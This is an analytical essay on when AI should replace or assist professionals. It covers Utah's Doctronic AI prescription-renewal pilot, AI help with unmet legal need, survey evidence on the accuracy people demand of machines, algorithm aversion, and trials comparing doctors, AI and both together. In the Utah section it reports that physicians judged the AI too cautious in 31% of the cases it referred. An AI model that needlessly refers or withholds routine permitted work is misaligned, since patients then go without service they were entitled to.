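Wider access can justify adding an AI system even when it doesn't justify replacing professionals. If professionals can serve only 400 of the 1,000 people who need help, replacing them with an AI system that serves everyone is better than leaving 600 people without help. But it is better still to give the AI system to those 600 and let the other 400 keep their professionals.

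Professionals for everyone, the arrangement in the last row, would be best even after paying their fees. But someone would have to pay $120,000 in fees for the 600 people, and there would have to be enough professionals to do the work. The case for AI therefore depends on a shortage of money or staff, and it weakens if the shortage could be fixed.

The result also depends on how much a person loses by getting no help. If that loss is less than $805, using the AI is worse than doing nothing. The 400 may also leave their professionals for the AI, because they can see that it costs $195 less but can't easily see the extra risk of error. Each person who switches raises the total by $105.

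### Prescription renewals in Utah

Access was one of Utah's main reasons for letting Doctronic's AI renew prescriptions. In *As Utah gives AI the power to prescribe some drugs* (Nolan, 2026), Margaret Busse, who runs the state's commerce department, said she hoped AI could lower costs and increase access in low-risk parts of medicine. The number of primary-care physicians per 10,000 Utah residents fell by 14% between 2020 and 2024, according to preliminary figures from OPLR, the state's office for reviewing professional licensing. State and federal law don't technically allow an AI program to handle prescriptions, but according to the Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026), Utah waived those requirements and the Food and Drug Administration signaled that it did not plan to intervene.

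The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) allows the AI to renew an existing prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days, but not to start a new one or change a treatment. The list of about 190 medicines includes statins, antidepressants, birth control and some blood thinners, but not controlled substances. Doctronic's *Utah AI Prescription Refill Formulary* also excludes drugs for attention deficit disorder and anything injected.

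The patient pays the $4 fee, proves their identity and photographs the pill bottle or label. The AI then checks a national database of dispensed prescriptions and asks about side effects, allergies, other medicines and recent health changes. It must pass the case to a physician if the answers conflict or fall outside the guidelines.

The review has three phases. The first covers 250 patients, although Nolan describes it as 250 renewals in each category of medicine. The second covers 1,000 patients. In the third, physicians check 5% to 10% of renewals each month.

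Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports results from the first five months, all in the first phase. The AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases and referred the other 28% to a physician. The first reviewer agreed with 91% of the recommendations and wanted more information, such as a laboratory result, for the other 9%, according to TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot*. A second physician then reviewed those cases. At least one of the two reviewers thought renewal was appropriate for 97% of the recommendations. Neither would have approved the remaining 3%, or about two in every 100 of all cases, as they stood. Physicians thought the AI had been too cautious in 31% of the cases it referred.

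These results are encouraging, but the reviewers were Doctronic's own physicians. The 97% figure is also biased upward, because a second physician reviewed only the cases where the first had disagreed with the AI, which could raise the agreement rate but not lower it. The reviewers also relied on the information the AI had collected, so they could easily miss a problem it had failed to ask about.

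A fairer standard would be how often physicians agree with each other. The State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a set of slides for the Medical Licensing Board, reports that reviewers agreed with the AI as often as they agreed with one another, but gives no figures. It also reports that the state had started an independent evaluation.

After about three months, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy knew of no serious safety incidents. It also had no robust evidence of benefits, because it had scheduled most measurements of them for later phases. Checking safety first is sensible, but anyone who argues for accepting some extra errors in return for better access needs evidence that access has improved.

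The later data on that point are unimpressive. Doctronic's founders told Nolan in January that tens of thousands of patients could use the system in its first year. By the end of September it had completed fewer than 600 renewals, about a quarter of the requests it received. The 72% in the early results is presumably a share of only those requests that reached a medical decision.

### Is the comparison with ordinary renewals fair?

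In a May 2026 memorandum, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy defended the Doctronic pilot by comparing it with the hurried queues, pharmacy refills and telehealth visits through which many patients already renew prescriptions without a full record. The office concluded that Doctronic's patients would not be much worse off than people using these channels, but conceded that the comparison is incomplete, partly because missing information matters most in long-term illness, which is what the AI handles.

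The comparison shows that demanding a full medical record would hold the AI to a stricter standard than some doctors, but those doctors may not be careful enough. The same memorandum links hurried approvals from a queue to medication errors. The comparison with pharmacists is also imperfect, because a pharmacist's emergency refill in Utah is meant to cover a gap until the patient can reach the prescriber, while the AI's renewal replaces the prescriber's decision.

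The office argued that a full record would add little safety because the list already excluded drugs that need routine laboratory monitoring. Yet it then proposed that patients have recent test results on file before renewing certain blood thinners, and soon after starting renewals of the diuretic chlorthalidone. It also proposed removing flecainide, a drug for irregular heartbeats, from the list. These precautions are sensible, but they weaken the claim that the list had already dealt with the problem.

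On the other side, the office cited an estimate that about 125,000 Americans die each year because they don't take their medicine as prescribed. Only some of those deaths are related to renewals. Matt Pavelle, one of Doctronic's founders, told Fierce Healthcare that about 30% of the problem comes from patients struggling to get the prescription, sometimes because they can't afford it. Utah has about 1% of the country's population, so on these figures a perfect renewal service there could prevent fewer than 400 deaths a year. That would still be a large benefit for a $4 service, if the estimates are right and the patients at risk use it.

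The Utah Medical Licensing Board learned of the agreement only after the system was live. On April 20, it called for the pilot's immediate suspension in a letter that 11 of its 14 members signed. The state refused the next day. The Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026) argued that the pilot already met the standard of care because a physician was reviewing every refill. This is a good answer for the first phase, but the board objected to AI making the decision, and from the second phase onward the AI's renewals go to the pharmacy before a physician sees them.

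Public Citizen (2026), a consumer group, supported the board's call, and the American College of Physicians (2026) urged the board to press for strong safeguards and continued physician oversight. The state and the board have since formed a joint working group.

Some objections concern what a patient loses even when the AI's decision is correct. Stanford Law School's *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026) notes that doctors use an expiring prescription to bring patients in for a checkup. A critic quoted by Drug Topics (2026) points out that a pharmacist, unlike the AI, can measure the blood pressure of someone renewing lisinopril, a blood-pressure drug. These are real losses for patients who would otherwise have seen someone, but not for those who would have gone without a checkup and run out of pills.

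This is the same pattern as in the example with 1,000 people, so the state could get more of the benefit at less risk by directing the AI to people who can't reach a prescriber. The pilot is also open to patients who have a regular doctor. Because the AI renews only existing prescriptions, it can help someone who has lost touch with a doctor but not someone who never had one.

Many of the AI's users could see a human doctor by video instead, which Doctronic said in its proposal to the state that it offered for $39. Anyone who can use the AI has most of what they need for a video visit, apart from the extra $35. Nobody has published an error rate for either the AI or the video doctors, but if the AI's were even one percentage point higher, saving $35 would be worthwhile only where an error costs less than $3,500.

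Utah is already extending the experiment. ABC News' *Utah medical company announces 'AI-powered prescriptions'* (2026) reports that another company received state authorization in October for a pilot of AI-written prescriptions. These are new prescriptions for acne, so the comparison with routine renewals does not apply to them. Michelle Mello, a health-law scholar at Stanford, had warned of this kind of "scope creep", in which a system is approved for one use and then extended to others with less scrutiny.

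### Unmet legal need

The shortage of help is greater in law. The Legal Services Corporation, which funds legal aid in the United States, reported in *The Justice Gap* (2022) that low-income Americans got no help, or not enough, with 92% of the civil legal problems that substantially affected them. They sought legal help for a quarter of their problems, and the offices the corporation funds turned away about half of the requests.

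Some of these people will lose automatically if they do nothing. *How Debt Collectors Are Transforming the Business of State Courts* (Pew Charitable Trusts, 2020) found that fewer than 10% of people sued over debts had a lawyer, while nearly all the companies suing them did. Where data were available, courts decided more than 70% of the cases by default, usually because the person never responded. An AI system that helps people file a response could make many mistakes and still leave most of its users better off, because a weak defense is rarely worse than none.

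In other legal matters, doing nothing is safer than acting on bad advice. An undocumented immigrant who files a hopeless application may draw the attention of the authorities. A tenant who is wrongly told they may withhold rent can lose a home they would otherwise have kept. In the terms of the example, the debtor's loss without help is well above $805, while the immigrant's may be close to zero. The debt cases therefore don't justify approving legal AI for everyone without a lawyer. Some of these people can also get help elsewhere, since many courts provide free forms and staff who explain them.

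### A worse service for poorer people

Many people dislike the arrangement that came out well in the example because it gives professionals to those who can pay and a less accurate machine to everyone else. Poorer people would suffer more of the errors, and they are usually less able to recover from them. A family with savings can pay for a second opinion or an appeal against a bad judgment.

The usual reply is that refusing people the AI doesn't get them a professional. In the example, the 600 people without help each lose $1,000, which is $300 more than the expected cost for those with a professional. With the AI, the difference falls to $105. Nobody is worse off and the gap is smaller, so it is hard to object to the AI on grounds of equality.

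I find the reply convincing when the alternative really is no help.

The case for a less accurate system is weaker when a cheap AI system changes what governments are willing to fund. Suppose a legislature was about to pay for professionals to help some of a group of 600 people, but cancels the plan because the AI is available. Compared with no help, the AI provides a benefit of $195 per person, or $117,000 for all 600. A professional provides a benefit of $300 per person, so the canceled plan would have done more good if it had reached more than 390 people.

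An organization can also combine AI with human staff rather than use a professional for every case or a machine alone. A clinic short of doctors can give AI help to its less-trained staff, as a group of Kenyan clinics did in a trial. A legal-aid office can let an AI system handle simple responses in debt cases and keep its lawyers for evictions. Both use the cheap system to make scarce professionals' time go further, so poorer people still get some of it.

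Utah's pilot can't yet show whether a $4 renewal narrows the gap. The state plans to study how the service affects particular groups of patients in later phases, and it acknowledges in its memorandum that nobody knows how the people who choose the service differ from those who don't. Those who choose it may be patients who have no doctor, or busy people who have one and would rather not call the office.

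## The view that machines should meet a higher standard than people

When researchers ask how accurate a medical AI system or a driverless car should be, people usually say it should make fewer mistakes than the person it replaces, and often far fewer. People have good reasons to want a margin of safety, but they also tend to judge a machine's mistakes more harshly than the same mistakes by a person, which makes it hard to tell how much of the margin is justified.

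### What people say they want

For *Acceptable accuracy for medical AI*, Arvidsson, Widén and colleagues (2026) mailed a questionnaire to random samples of 500 physicians and 500 other adults in Sweden. The response rate was 45% among physicians and 31% among the public. The questionnaire described three tasks: deciding which patients with chest pain need referral, doing the same for sore throats, and spotting heart attacks on an ECG, a recording of the heart's electrical activity. It stated how well people do each task now and asked how many cases an AI system could acceptably miss or refer needlessly.

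| Chest pain | Nurse now | Physicians' limit for AI | Public's limit for AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emergencies referred, per 100 | 84 | at least 95 | 100 |
| Needless referrals, per 100 patients who don't need one | 66 | at most 50 | at most 50 |

The answers for sore throats and ECGs followed a similar pattern. The public wanted no missed emergencies and also fewer false alarms. An AI system that caught 90 emergencies and made 60 needless referrals would be better than the nurse in both respects but would still fail to meet that standard. In the University of Gothenburg's *AI must outperform physicians*, Arvidsson points out that an AI system could catch every serious disease by calling all patients sick, but would then be useless.

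Radiology staff at a Copenhagen hospital said they would accept fewer mistakes from AI than from people in diagnosing knee osteoarthritis from X-rays. *Should artificial intelligence have lower acceptable error rates than humans?* (Lenskjold, Nybing and colleagues, 2023) reports an informal phone poll taken at a morning meeting, after the hospital's new AI system had misdiagnosed its first patient. The 44 staff in the analysis accepted an average error rate of 11.3% from people and 6.8% from AI. These averages exclude one person who would have accepted 80% from AI. Including that answer raises them to about 11.7% and 8.4%, which leaves a smaller gap.

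In earlier tests, human readers disagreed with experts on 10% to 14% of such X-rays, and this AI system disagreed on 13%. Human readers roughly met the limit the staff had set for people, but neither they nor the AI system met the stricter limit set for AI.

People want a larger margin from driverless cars. Liu, Wang and Vincent, in *Self-Driving Vehicles against Human Drivers*, asked about 1,000 people in China and South Korea to rate various risks of death on the road. Half rated the risks of human driving and half rated those of self-driving. For the same share of people to accept the risk, self-driving cars had to be four to five times as safe as human-driven ones. For injuries, the ratio was 4.0 in South Korea and 2.4 in China. Waymo's reported 82% reduction in injury crashes would make its cars more than five times as safe by that measure, so a standard this high may be achievable.

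However, people don't hold existing services to their stated limits either. Half of the Korean respondents accepted human driving only if it killed no more than about one person in 100,000 each year. The actual rate was more than eight, but Koreans continued to drive. Dutch family doctors surveyed for *The conundrum of acute chest pain in general practice* wanted to miss no more than 0.1% to 1% of heart attacks and related emergencies. Studies put the actual rate at 0.7% to 2% in regular hours, and higher when out-of-hours clinics are included.

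People can also overestimate how many errors they will accept. Before a British hospital service introduced software to prioritize chest X-rays, radiologists predicted that they would tolerate some false alarms. *Patient and staff acceptability of an artificial intelligence software* reports that few found the number of false alarms acceptable once they were using the software.

People seem to care less about whether a machine is involved when they choose between options that also differ in other ways, such as accuracy. In *The acceptability to patients with macular disease to have retreatment decisions made by AI*, patients ranked different ways of reading their tests. The error rate and whether there was a second reader mattered much more to them than whether the reader was a person or an AI system, although several wrote that AI should not be used at all.

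### Reasons for a margin of safety

A system can do well in tests and badly on cases that the tests left out. Researchers at Mount Sinai in New York tried ChatGPT Health, which OpenAI had already released, on 60 written scenarios. TechCentral.ie's *ChatGPT Health underestimates life-threatening situations in new study* (2026) reports that it failed to direct patients to suitable urgent care in more than half of the emergencies. It handled textbook examples well but struggled when the danger was less obvious.

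Requiring AI systems to outperform professionals by a margin leaves room for them to do worse in practice than in testing. If professionals miss 5% of serious cases and an AI system misses 2% in testing, its miss rate could double to 4% in practice and patients would still be better off. But no reasonable margin is large enough to offset failure in half of all emergencies, so a higher standard can't replace testing on ambiguous cases.

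Buyers also have reason to doubt the seller's figures. Arvidsson and colleagues note that developers largely set the performance targets for medical AI. Patients in the focus groups for *Patients’ Perspectives on the Implementation of AI in Radiological Diagnostics* feared that commercial motives would keep companies from checking their data enough. The figures can be too good even if every company is honest. Suppose five AI systems all have a true error rate of 5%, and each company tests its own on 200 cases. By chance, the lowest measured error rate will typically be about 3%, and a hospital that compares the five will buy that system. An independent test of the chosen system would be a better remedy than a higher standard, because it would show how much the company's figure understates the error rate.

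Replacing professionals can also be hard to reverse. Suppose the wrong choice, whichever it is, causes ten extra deaths a year. A hospital that wrongly keeps its professionals can switch to AI after a year, with ten extra deaths, but one that wrongly dismisses them may need five years to rebuild the team, with 50 extra deaths. Switching therefore leads to fewer expected deaths only if the hospital is at least 83% sure that the AI is better (50 divided by 60). If the hospital keeps enough staff to switch back within a year, the threshold falls to 50%.

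Finally, the people affected usually haven't chosen the new risk. Liu and colleagues cite research showing that people find a risk less acceptable when it is new or outside their control. Patients have no say when their hospital replaces a doctor with an AI system. They don't choose to have a tired doctor either, so the lack of choice is a weak objection by itself. The objection is stronger when the switch harms people who would have been safe before.

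*A novel statistical framework for quantifying risks and benefits of AI automation* considers an AI system that would clear some breast-screening mammograms without a radiologist reading them. The 85,220 cleared scans included 223 cancers. Radiologists had missed 82 of these, so the switch would add 141 missed cancers. If radiologists then found half of the 66 cancers they had previously missed among the scans they still read, the net increase would fall to 108. But the 141 patients could still say that a radiologist would have found their cancer.

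### Algorithm aversion

*An Anatomy of Algorithm Aversion* (Sunstein and Gaffe, 2025) defines algorithm aversion as preferring a human decision-maker to an algorithm even though algorithms generally do better. The best-known evidence comes from five experiments in *Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015). In one, participants used facts from business students' applications to predict how well the students had done. Some participants first saw 15 forecasts by a statistical model, some made 15 themselves, some did both and some did neither. All then chose whether their own forecasts or the model's would determine a bonus of up to $10.

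The model was more accurate than people in all five experiments. Of the participants who saw both perform, 83% saw the model do better. Yet participants who saw both were less likely to bet on the model than those who had never seen it work. Seeing people make mistakes did not significantly reduce participants' willingness to bet on people.

The model in the student experiment was unimpressive, but it would have earned participants an average of $1.78 out of $10, compared with $1.38 for their own forecasts. They had reason to lose confidence in it, but not to choose their own, worse forecasts instead. Participants were also more willing to bet on the model over a stranger's forecasts than over their own. Dietvorst and colleagues suggest that aversion to algorithms may be stronger among people whom the algorithm threatens to replace, although the Swedish physicians set a lower standard for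 AI than the public did.

Later research suggests that the aversion is usually mild. Zehnle, Hildebrand and Valenzuela (2025) combined 440 results from about 76,000 participants and found a small average preference against AI, which varied widely with context and was changing quickly. MIT's *How we really judge AI* (2025) describes a review of 163 studies, in which people preferred AI only when they thought it more capable than a person and did not think the task needed personal treatment. They tended to resist AI in medical diagnosis because they felt a person would better understand their circumstances.

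Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2018) found in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* that people are also more willing to use an imperfect algorithm if they can modify its forecasts even slightly. According to Boston University's *Human Aversion to Algorithms and Ways to Overcome It*, it made little difference whether they could change a forecast by 10, 5 or 2. A hospital could therefore win acceptance for an AI system by letting doctors make small corrections, even if these don't improve its decisions.

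Part of the aversion may be a preference for whatever is already in use. In *Using conventional framing to offset bias against algorithmic errors* (Tariq, Fugelsang and Koehler, 2025), participants judged a test in which either an admissions officer or an algorithm failed to spot 16 of 30 students who would not graduate. When officers were the usual method, participants rated the algorithm's failure at 5.01 out of 6 for seriousness and concern, and the officer's same failure at 4.23. When algorithms were the usual method, the gap shrank from 0.78 to 0.31.

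This is not necessarily a bias, since participants read that the usual method had been in place for ten years and that most of the field used it, which is a reason to be less alarmed by one bad test. The result also supports testing an AI system carefully before it replaces professionals, because people may examine its mistakes less critically once it has become the usual method.

### Is a higher bar a double standard?

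Swedish women interviewed for *Women’s perceptions and attitudes towards the use of AI in mammography* were much more forgiving of a radiologist who missed a cancer than of an AI system that did, because "to err is human". Most expected technology in health care not to make mistakes. This looks like a double standard, since a missed cancer does the patient the same harm either way. Two of the women made a better argument, that an AI system could repeat the same error across many patients.

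In *Do We Expect More from Radiology AI than from Radiologists?*, Mazurowski (2021) argues that people are right to distrust radiology AI, because it is hard to know how a poorly understood system will behave in unexpected situations. He objects that they don't distrust radiologists in the same way, even though human judgment is also biased and hard to explain. Hospitals could respond by testing radiologists more instead of testing AI less.

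A consistent standard would base the margin on how much is known about the performance of whoever does the work. A new AI system would then need a larger margin than a radiologist with 20 years of measured results, while a system with a million measured readings would need a smaller one than a radiologist who qualified last month.

### What a higher bar costs

If an AI system already makes fewer serious errors than the people doing the work, each month of delay leads to additional serious errors, equal to the number of cases that month multiplied by the difference in serious error rates. For example, *Should we leave paediatric emergency triage to artificial intelligence?* reports that nurses identified 37.2% of critically ill children and ChatGPT 4o identified 82.9%, with specificities of 99.9% and 98.0% respectively. The study's figures imply that about 86 in every 1,000 children were critically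 ill.

In a department that sees 1,000 children a month, nurses would miss 54 of the 86 critical cases and ChatGPT 4o would miss 15. Each month of delay would therefore mean 39 more missed cases and about 17 fewer false alarms. A minimum sensitivity of 95%, which the Swedish physicians wanted for chest pain, would rule out ChatGPT 4o. It would allow another model, Grok 3, which found 97.7% of the critical cases but would raise about 142 false alarms a month.

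Staff may notice later that a child whose case was missed at triage is getting worse, so a missed case is not always a disaster. The harm from waiting for something better than ChatGPT 4o also depends on how good the nurses are. If they caught 84% of critical cases, like the nurse in the Swedish survey, waiting would do no harm.

Delay can be worthwhile if someone uses the time for testing. Suppose an AI system would prevent 20 serious errors a month, and further testing has a 10% chance of revealing a flaw that would otherwise cause 1,000 serious errors before anyone noticed. The testing prevents 100 errors on average, so it justifies a delay of up to five months. Judging by the RAND model of driverless cars, waiting only for the system to improve is harder to defend, unless early accidents would set off the public backlash that Liu and colleagues also warn about.

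### A bar that falls as evidence accumulates

Much of the disagreement is about how to treat an AI system with a short record, so one answer is to set a strict standard at first and relax it as the record grows. If professionals err in 5% of cases, for example, a regulator could let the AI system replace them once its results are good enough that a system with their error rate would have at most a 5% chance of doing as well by luck.

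| Cases tested | Most errors allowed | Highest error rate allowed |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 1% |
| 1,000 | 38 | 3.8% |
| 10,000 | 463 | 4.6% |

After 100 cases, the system has to look five times as accurate as the professionals, roughly the margin people want from driverless cars. After 10,000, it only has to look slightly better. A system with a true error rate of 4% has about a 9% chance of passing the first test but is almost certain to pass the last. The regulator should set the checkpoints in advance, because a system tested after every case has more chances to pass by luck.

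The AI system can build this record before anyone depends on it by deciding each case alongside a professional, whose decision is the one used. A service with 10,000 cases a month would need one month, provided it could find out which decisions were right. Utah's staged review of prescription renewals also reduces human checks as cases accumulate.

The table allows only for chance. The regulator would also need an allowance for untested conditions, and should reduce it only as the system performs well in different hospitals and with different kinds of patients. An independent body should do the counting, and hospitals should keep enough professionals to take the work back if the results get worse.

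Frequent updates are a practical difficulty. Lenskjold and colleagues note that AI medical devices approved in the United States are usually "locked", so they always give the same result for the same X-ray. Results from ten thousand cases are good evidence about a locked system, but weaker evidence about its successor. A company that replaces its model every few months could first test each new version on the stored cases, as long as it had not used them for training.

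Even if people came to accept a lower standard for machines, they could still turn against a system after one visible mistake. With a 13% error rate, the Copenhagen system had about a one-in-eight chance of getting its first patient wrong, yet when it did, team members were surprised by how skeptical they became. Staff will find it easier to tell an ordinary mistake from a sign that the system is failing if the hospital tells them before the launch how many errors to expect each week from the AI system and from their colleagues.

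## The view that professionals should keep the work and use AI

The main American doctors' organizations want doctors to use AI and stay in charge of their patients' care. On this view, an AI system working alone should replace a professional only if it does better than a professional who uses AI, because a good clinic can now offer care from doctors who use AI.

Most doctors now use AI at work. In a March 2026 survey by the American Medical Association (AMA), 81% said they did, and Southwick reports that this share has doubled since 2023. Much of this use is clerical, such as writing up conversations with patients, so the survey doesn't show that 81% of doctors use AI for diagnosis.

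The AMA prefers the term "augmented intelligence", and the American College of Physicians holds that AI should support a physician's judgment, not replace it, according to epocrates. In August 2026, the AMA and the Digital Medicine Society published a framework that leaves physicians responsible for weighing competing risks and fitting decisions to each patient's circumstances and goals. John Whyte, who runs the AMA, told Axios that he doesn't think performing a diagnostic test amounts to practicing medicine. The AMA represents physicians, whose jobs are at stake, so it has as clear an interest in the answer as the investors who helped write the JAMA essay on autonomous AI.

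Offcall's *What Physicians Get Wrong About AI in Healthcare* describes Robert Wachter as convinced that AI won't replace doctors, but that it will force medicine to work out what people should be doing.

### The doorman

Wachter answered the JAMA essay with his own essay, *On Straw Men and Doormen*. The title refers to the "doorman fallacy", a business story told by Rory Sutherland, vice chairman of the advertising agency Ogilvy UK. In YesPress's retelling, a consultant learns what a hotel pays its doorman, observes that his stated job is to open a door, and replaces him. The hotel then finds out that he also hailed taxis, recognized regular guests and watched the street. If a doctor is like the doorman, diagnosis is only part of the job. A test of diagnosis would not measure whether a doctor can persuade a frightened patient to have a biopsy, or realize that a patient has stopped taking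 a drug because of its price.

Wachter conceded in his essay that once someone has selected the relevant facts, AI will often diagnose and choose treatment better than doctors do, and that doctors who step in may sometimes make things worse. Wachter (2026), in *Straw Men and Doormen, Revisited*, also expects AI eventually to manage what doctors call problem representation, turning a messy real case into a short, accurate statement of what needs explaining. He still thinks the JAMA essay neglects what physicians do besides diagnosing and choosing treatments, and that patients will probably keep valuing that other work.

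Ezekiel Emanuel and Abe Baker-Butler, two of the JAMA essay's four authors, reply in the rest of that post. They like the analogy but say it fails for medicine, because keeping a doorman doesn't cause deaths. They write that doctors make the wrong diagnosis in about 12 million cases a year, and that between 15% and 35% of older Americans living outside institutions are prescribed drugs on a standard list of those inappropriate for their age. They compare keeping the doctor to letting people drive cars with automatic safety features when driverless cars would kill fewer people.

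The point about doormen is a good one, but the figures mostly come from doctors working without today's AI, and Wachter is defending doctors who have it. A program that warns the doctor whenever a prescription is on the list could prevent many of those prescriptions without replacing anyone. To show that AI should replace doctors, Emanuel and Baker-Butler need evidence that doctors who can see the AI system's advice still do worse than the system alone.

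The analogy has a weakness that their reply doesn't mention, which is that a hotel can install an automatic door and still employ someone to greet guests. A clinic could likewise let an AI system choose the treatment and employ a nurse or a doctor to examine, explain and reassure. Wachter's argument is a reason to keep people in the clinic, but it doesn't show that they should choose the treatment. The AMA's framework suggests a reason they should, which is that the right treatment depends on what the patient wants. An 88-year-old who would rather feel well than take a fifth pill may be right to refuse a drug that the guideline recommends, and a study that scores agreement with guidelines would count a doctor who respected that choice as mistaken. Some people also want a human to decide, however accurate the alternative.

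### Who gets the facts from the patient?

The two sides disagree most sharply about history-taking, in which a doctor questions a patient to find out what has happened. Wachter relies on an Oxford study by Bean and colleagues (2026), who gave about 1,300 members of the public written medical scenarios and asked them what was wrong and where to seek help. AI models given the scenarios directly named a relevant condition about 95% of the time, but people using the same models did so less than 35% of the time. Wachter argues that this is because patients usually don't know which facts matter, so a doctor has to ask.

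Emanuel and Baker-Butler object that the participants were describing somebody else's symptoms, not their own. In one case, "the worst headache" of a patient's life became a bad one. They argue that a person who really had that headache would have said so. This is fair, although real patients play down their symptoms too. For example, a man who has decided that his chest pain is indigestion may not mention that it started while he was climbing stairs.

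In reply, they cite a trial of AMIE, a Google system built to interview patients. Actors played patients in 159 scenarios and typed their answers to either AMIE or a primary care physician. Specialists rated AMIE favorably for drawing out the main complaint in 97% of cases, compared with 50% for the physicians. For family history, the figures were 50% and 21%. But *Toward a test of medical AI superintelligence* notes that the text chat was unfamiliar to the physicians. They also could not see whether a patient was gray and sweating.

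People acted out an illness in both studies, so that can't explain why the results differ. A more likely reason is that AMIE led the conversation by asking questions, while the Oxford participants had to decide for themselves what to tell a general-purpose chatbot. If that is the reason, Wachter is right that somebody has to draw out the facts, but it doesn't have to be a doctor.

### Three trials with three scores

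A study can show whether doctors improve on an AI system's answers only if it scores doctors alone, doctors with AI, and AI alone on the same cases. *Toward a test of medical AI superintelligence* lists three randomized trials that report all three scores.

Goh and colleagues (2024) gave 50 physicians six written cases based on real patients. Half could consult GPT-4, a model OpenAI released in 2023, as well as their usual references. Graders scored both the physicians' reasoning and their final diagnoses. Goh and colleagues (2025) ran a similar trial in which 92 physicians decided what to do for the patients in five cases, with the facts revealed in stages. McDuff and colleagues (2025) used 302 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. Twenty physicians listed up to ten possible diagnoses for each case, with help from either internet search or a Google model. A list counted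 as correct if it included the right diagnosis.

| Trial | Physicians | Physicians with AI | AI alone | Share of the gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goh and colleagues (2024), diagnosis | 74% | 76% | 92% | 11% |
| Goh and colleagues (2025), management | 35.7% | 43.0% | 43.7% | 91% |
| McDuff and colleagues (2025), diagnosis | 44.4% | 51.7% | 59.1% | 50% |

The last column shows how much physicians gained from using the AI, as a share of what they would have gained by matching its performance. In the first trial, they gained 2 of a possible 18 points, a gain small enough to be due to chance.

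*Why are humans still in the loop with advancing AI capabilities?* (2026) describes results of this kind as contradicting the "fundamental theorem" of medical informatics, the idea that a person and a computer do better together. Charles Friedman's original version, published in 2009, was only that a person with a computer does better than the same person without one. The three trials are consistent with that version but count against the stronger belief that adding a person to the computer improves the result.

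How much doctors gain from AI seems to depend heavily on how they use it. In the 2024 trial, the researchers had carefully written the instructions for the AI working alone, while the physicians had no special training in using it. *From Tool to Teammate* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2025) tested a more structured arrangement with 70 clinicians. The clinician and the AI assessed the case separately, and the AI then set out where they agreed and differed. Clinicians scored 85% if they saw the AI's opinion first and 82% if they gave their own first, compared with 75% for those with ordinary references. The AI alone scored 90%, which was not significantly different from either AI-assisted score. On these figures, seeing the AI's opinion first closed two-thirds of the gap between clinicians using ordinary references and the AI alone.

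These trials all used written cases in which someone had already gathered and organized the facts, so they test the part of the job that Wachter has conceded. The models they used are also old by now. A stronger model raises the score for AI alone, but it raises doctors' scores only as far as they take its advice. In the newer study by Wu and colleagues, many AI systems working alone still outscored generalists who had AI help.

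### What happened in 461 real visits

Emanuel and Baker-Butler put most weight on a study of real patients by Zeltzer and colleagues (2025). Patients of an online urgent-care service answered about 25 questions from an AI system made by K Health. The system also read their medical records and suggested a diagnosis and treatment. A physician who could see the suggestions then held a video visit. Other physicians later judged the AI's decisions optimal or reasonable in 86% of cases and the treating physicians' in 79%.

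According to the physician Arman Shahriar in *Artificial Intelligence in Clinical Medicine*, the study's researchers started with 1,023 visits and kept 733 with common complaints, mostly respiratory or urinary. They then dropped 94 for incomplete records, 133 because the AI was not confident enough to recommend anything, and 45 that a physician hadn't handled. The remaining 461 are less than half of the original visits. The 133 cases without an AI recommendation make up 21% of those with complete records, and they may well include the hardest ones.

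The physicians who rated the decisions knew which ones came from the AI, and eight of the study's authors worked for K Health. The doctor and the AI differed in some way in 199 visits, and in 114 of those the first two raters disagreed so much that a third had to step in. Shahriar points out that the study doesn't explain what these disputes were about or whether settling them favored the doctor or the AI.

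In 111 of the 199 visits, the physician or the AI made an inadequate or potentially harmful recommendation. The worse recommendation came from the physician 71 times and from the AI 40 times. If the ratings are right, always following the AI would have avoided a net 31 poor decisions, or about seven per 100 visits. This is evidence against giving doctors the final decision in simple cases, and it counters the objection that AI does well only when someone else has already organized the facts. But a doctor who chose the better recommendation each time would have avoided all 71 of the physicians' errors without making the AI's 40, so a good second opinion could still have helped. Some of these doctors may also have barely looked at the AI's suggestions, even though they had access to them.

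### How a doctor can make the answer worse

Emanuel told Southwick that as AI improves, a doctor who changes its answer is more and more likely to be introducing an error. A short formula makes the argument exact. Let *a* be the AI's accuracy, *r* the share of its errors that the doctor corrects, and *w* the share of its correct answers that the doctor wrongly changes. The accuracy of the two together is then

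$$a + (1-a)\,r - a\,w$$

The doctor improves the result only if the second term is larger than the third. The table shows 10,000 cases in which a doctor corrects half of the AI's errors and wrongly changes 5% of its correct answers.

| AI alone | Errors corrected | Errors introduced | AI and doctor together |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 1,000 | 400 | 86% |
| 95% | 250 | 475 | 92.8% |
| 99.9% | 5 | 500 | 95% |

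The same doctor improves the results of the weakest system but worsens those of the other two. The doctor would improve on the 99.9% system, Emanuel's own example, only if they wrongly changed no more than one in 2,000 of its correct answers.

The argument assumes that the doctor keeps overruling the system at the same rate however good it gets, but doctors who know its record might overrule it much less often. The formula also counts every error equally. In the middle row, the doctor introduces 1.9 errors for each one corrected, so the doctor is still worth having if the corrected errors are, on average, more than 1.9 times as harmful as the introduced ones. That could easily be true of a doctor who catches fatal doses and makes needless changes to cough syrup prescriptions.

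Doctors also make the opposite mistake of accepting advice they should have rejected. This automation bias lowers *r*. *When you work with intelligent machines, who gets to name the diagnosis* (Bihorac, 2026) describes a trial in Lahore by Ihsan Qazi and colleagues. In one case, a woman had drooping eyelids, weakness that grew during the day, and antibodies that pointed to myasthenia gravis, a treatable disease of the nerves and muscles. The researchers had planted an error in the AI's advice, which suggested ALS, a usually fatal disease, and cited a muscle test that the physicians had never been given.

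All 44 physicians in the trial had taken a 20-hour course on AI that covered how to evaluate its answers. Each worked through six cases. Physicians who received accurate AI advice in every case averaged 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, while those whose advice contained errors in three cases averaged 73.3%. If the whole difference came from those three cases, the flawed advice lowered scores by about 23 points in each.

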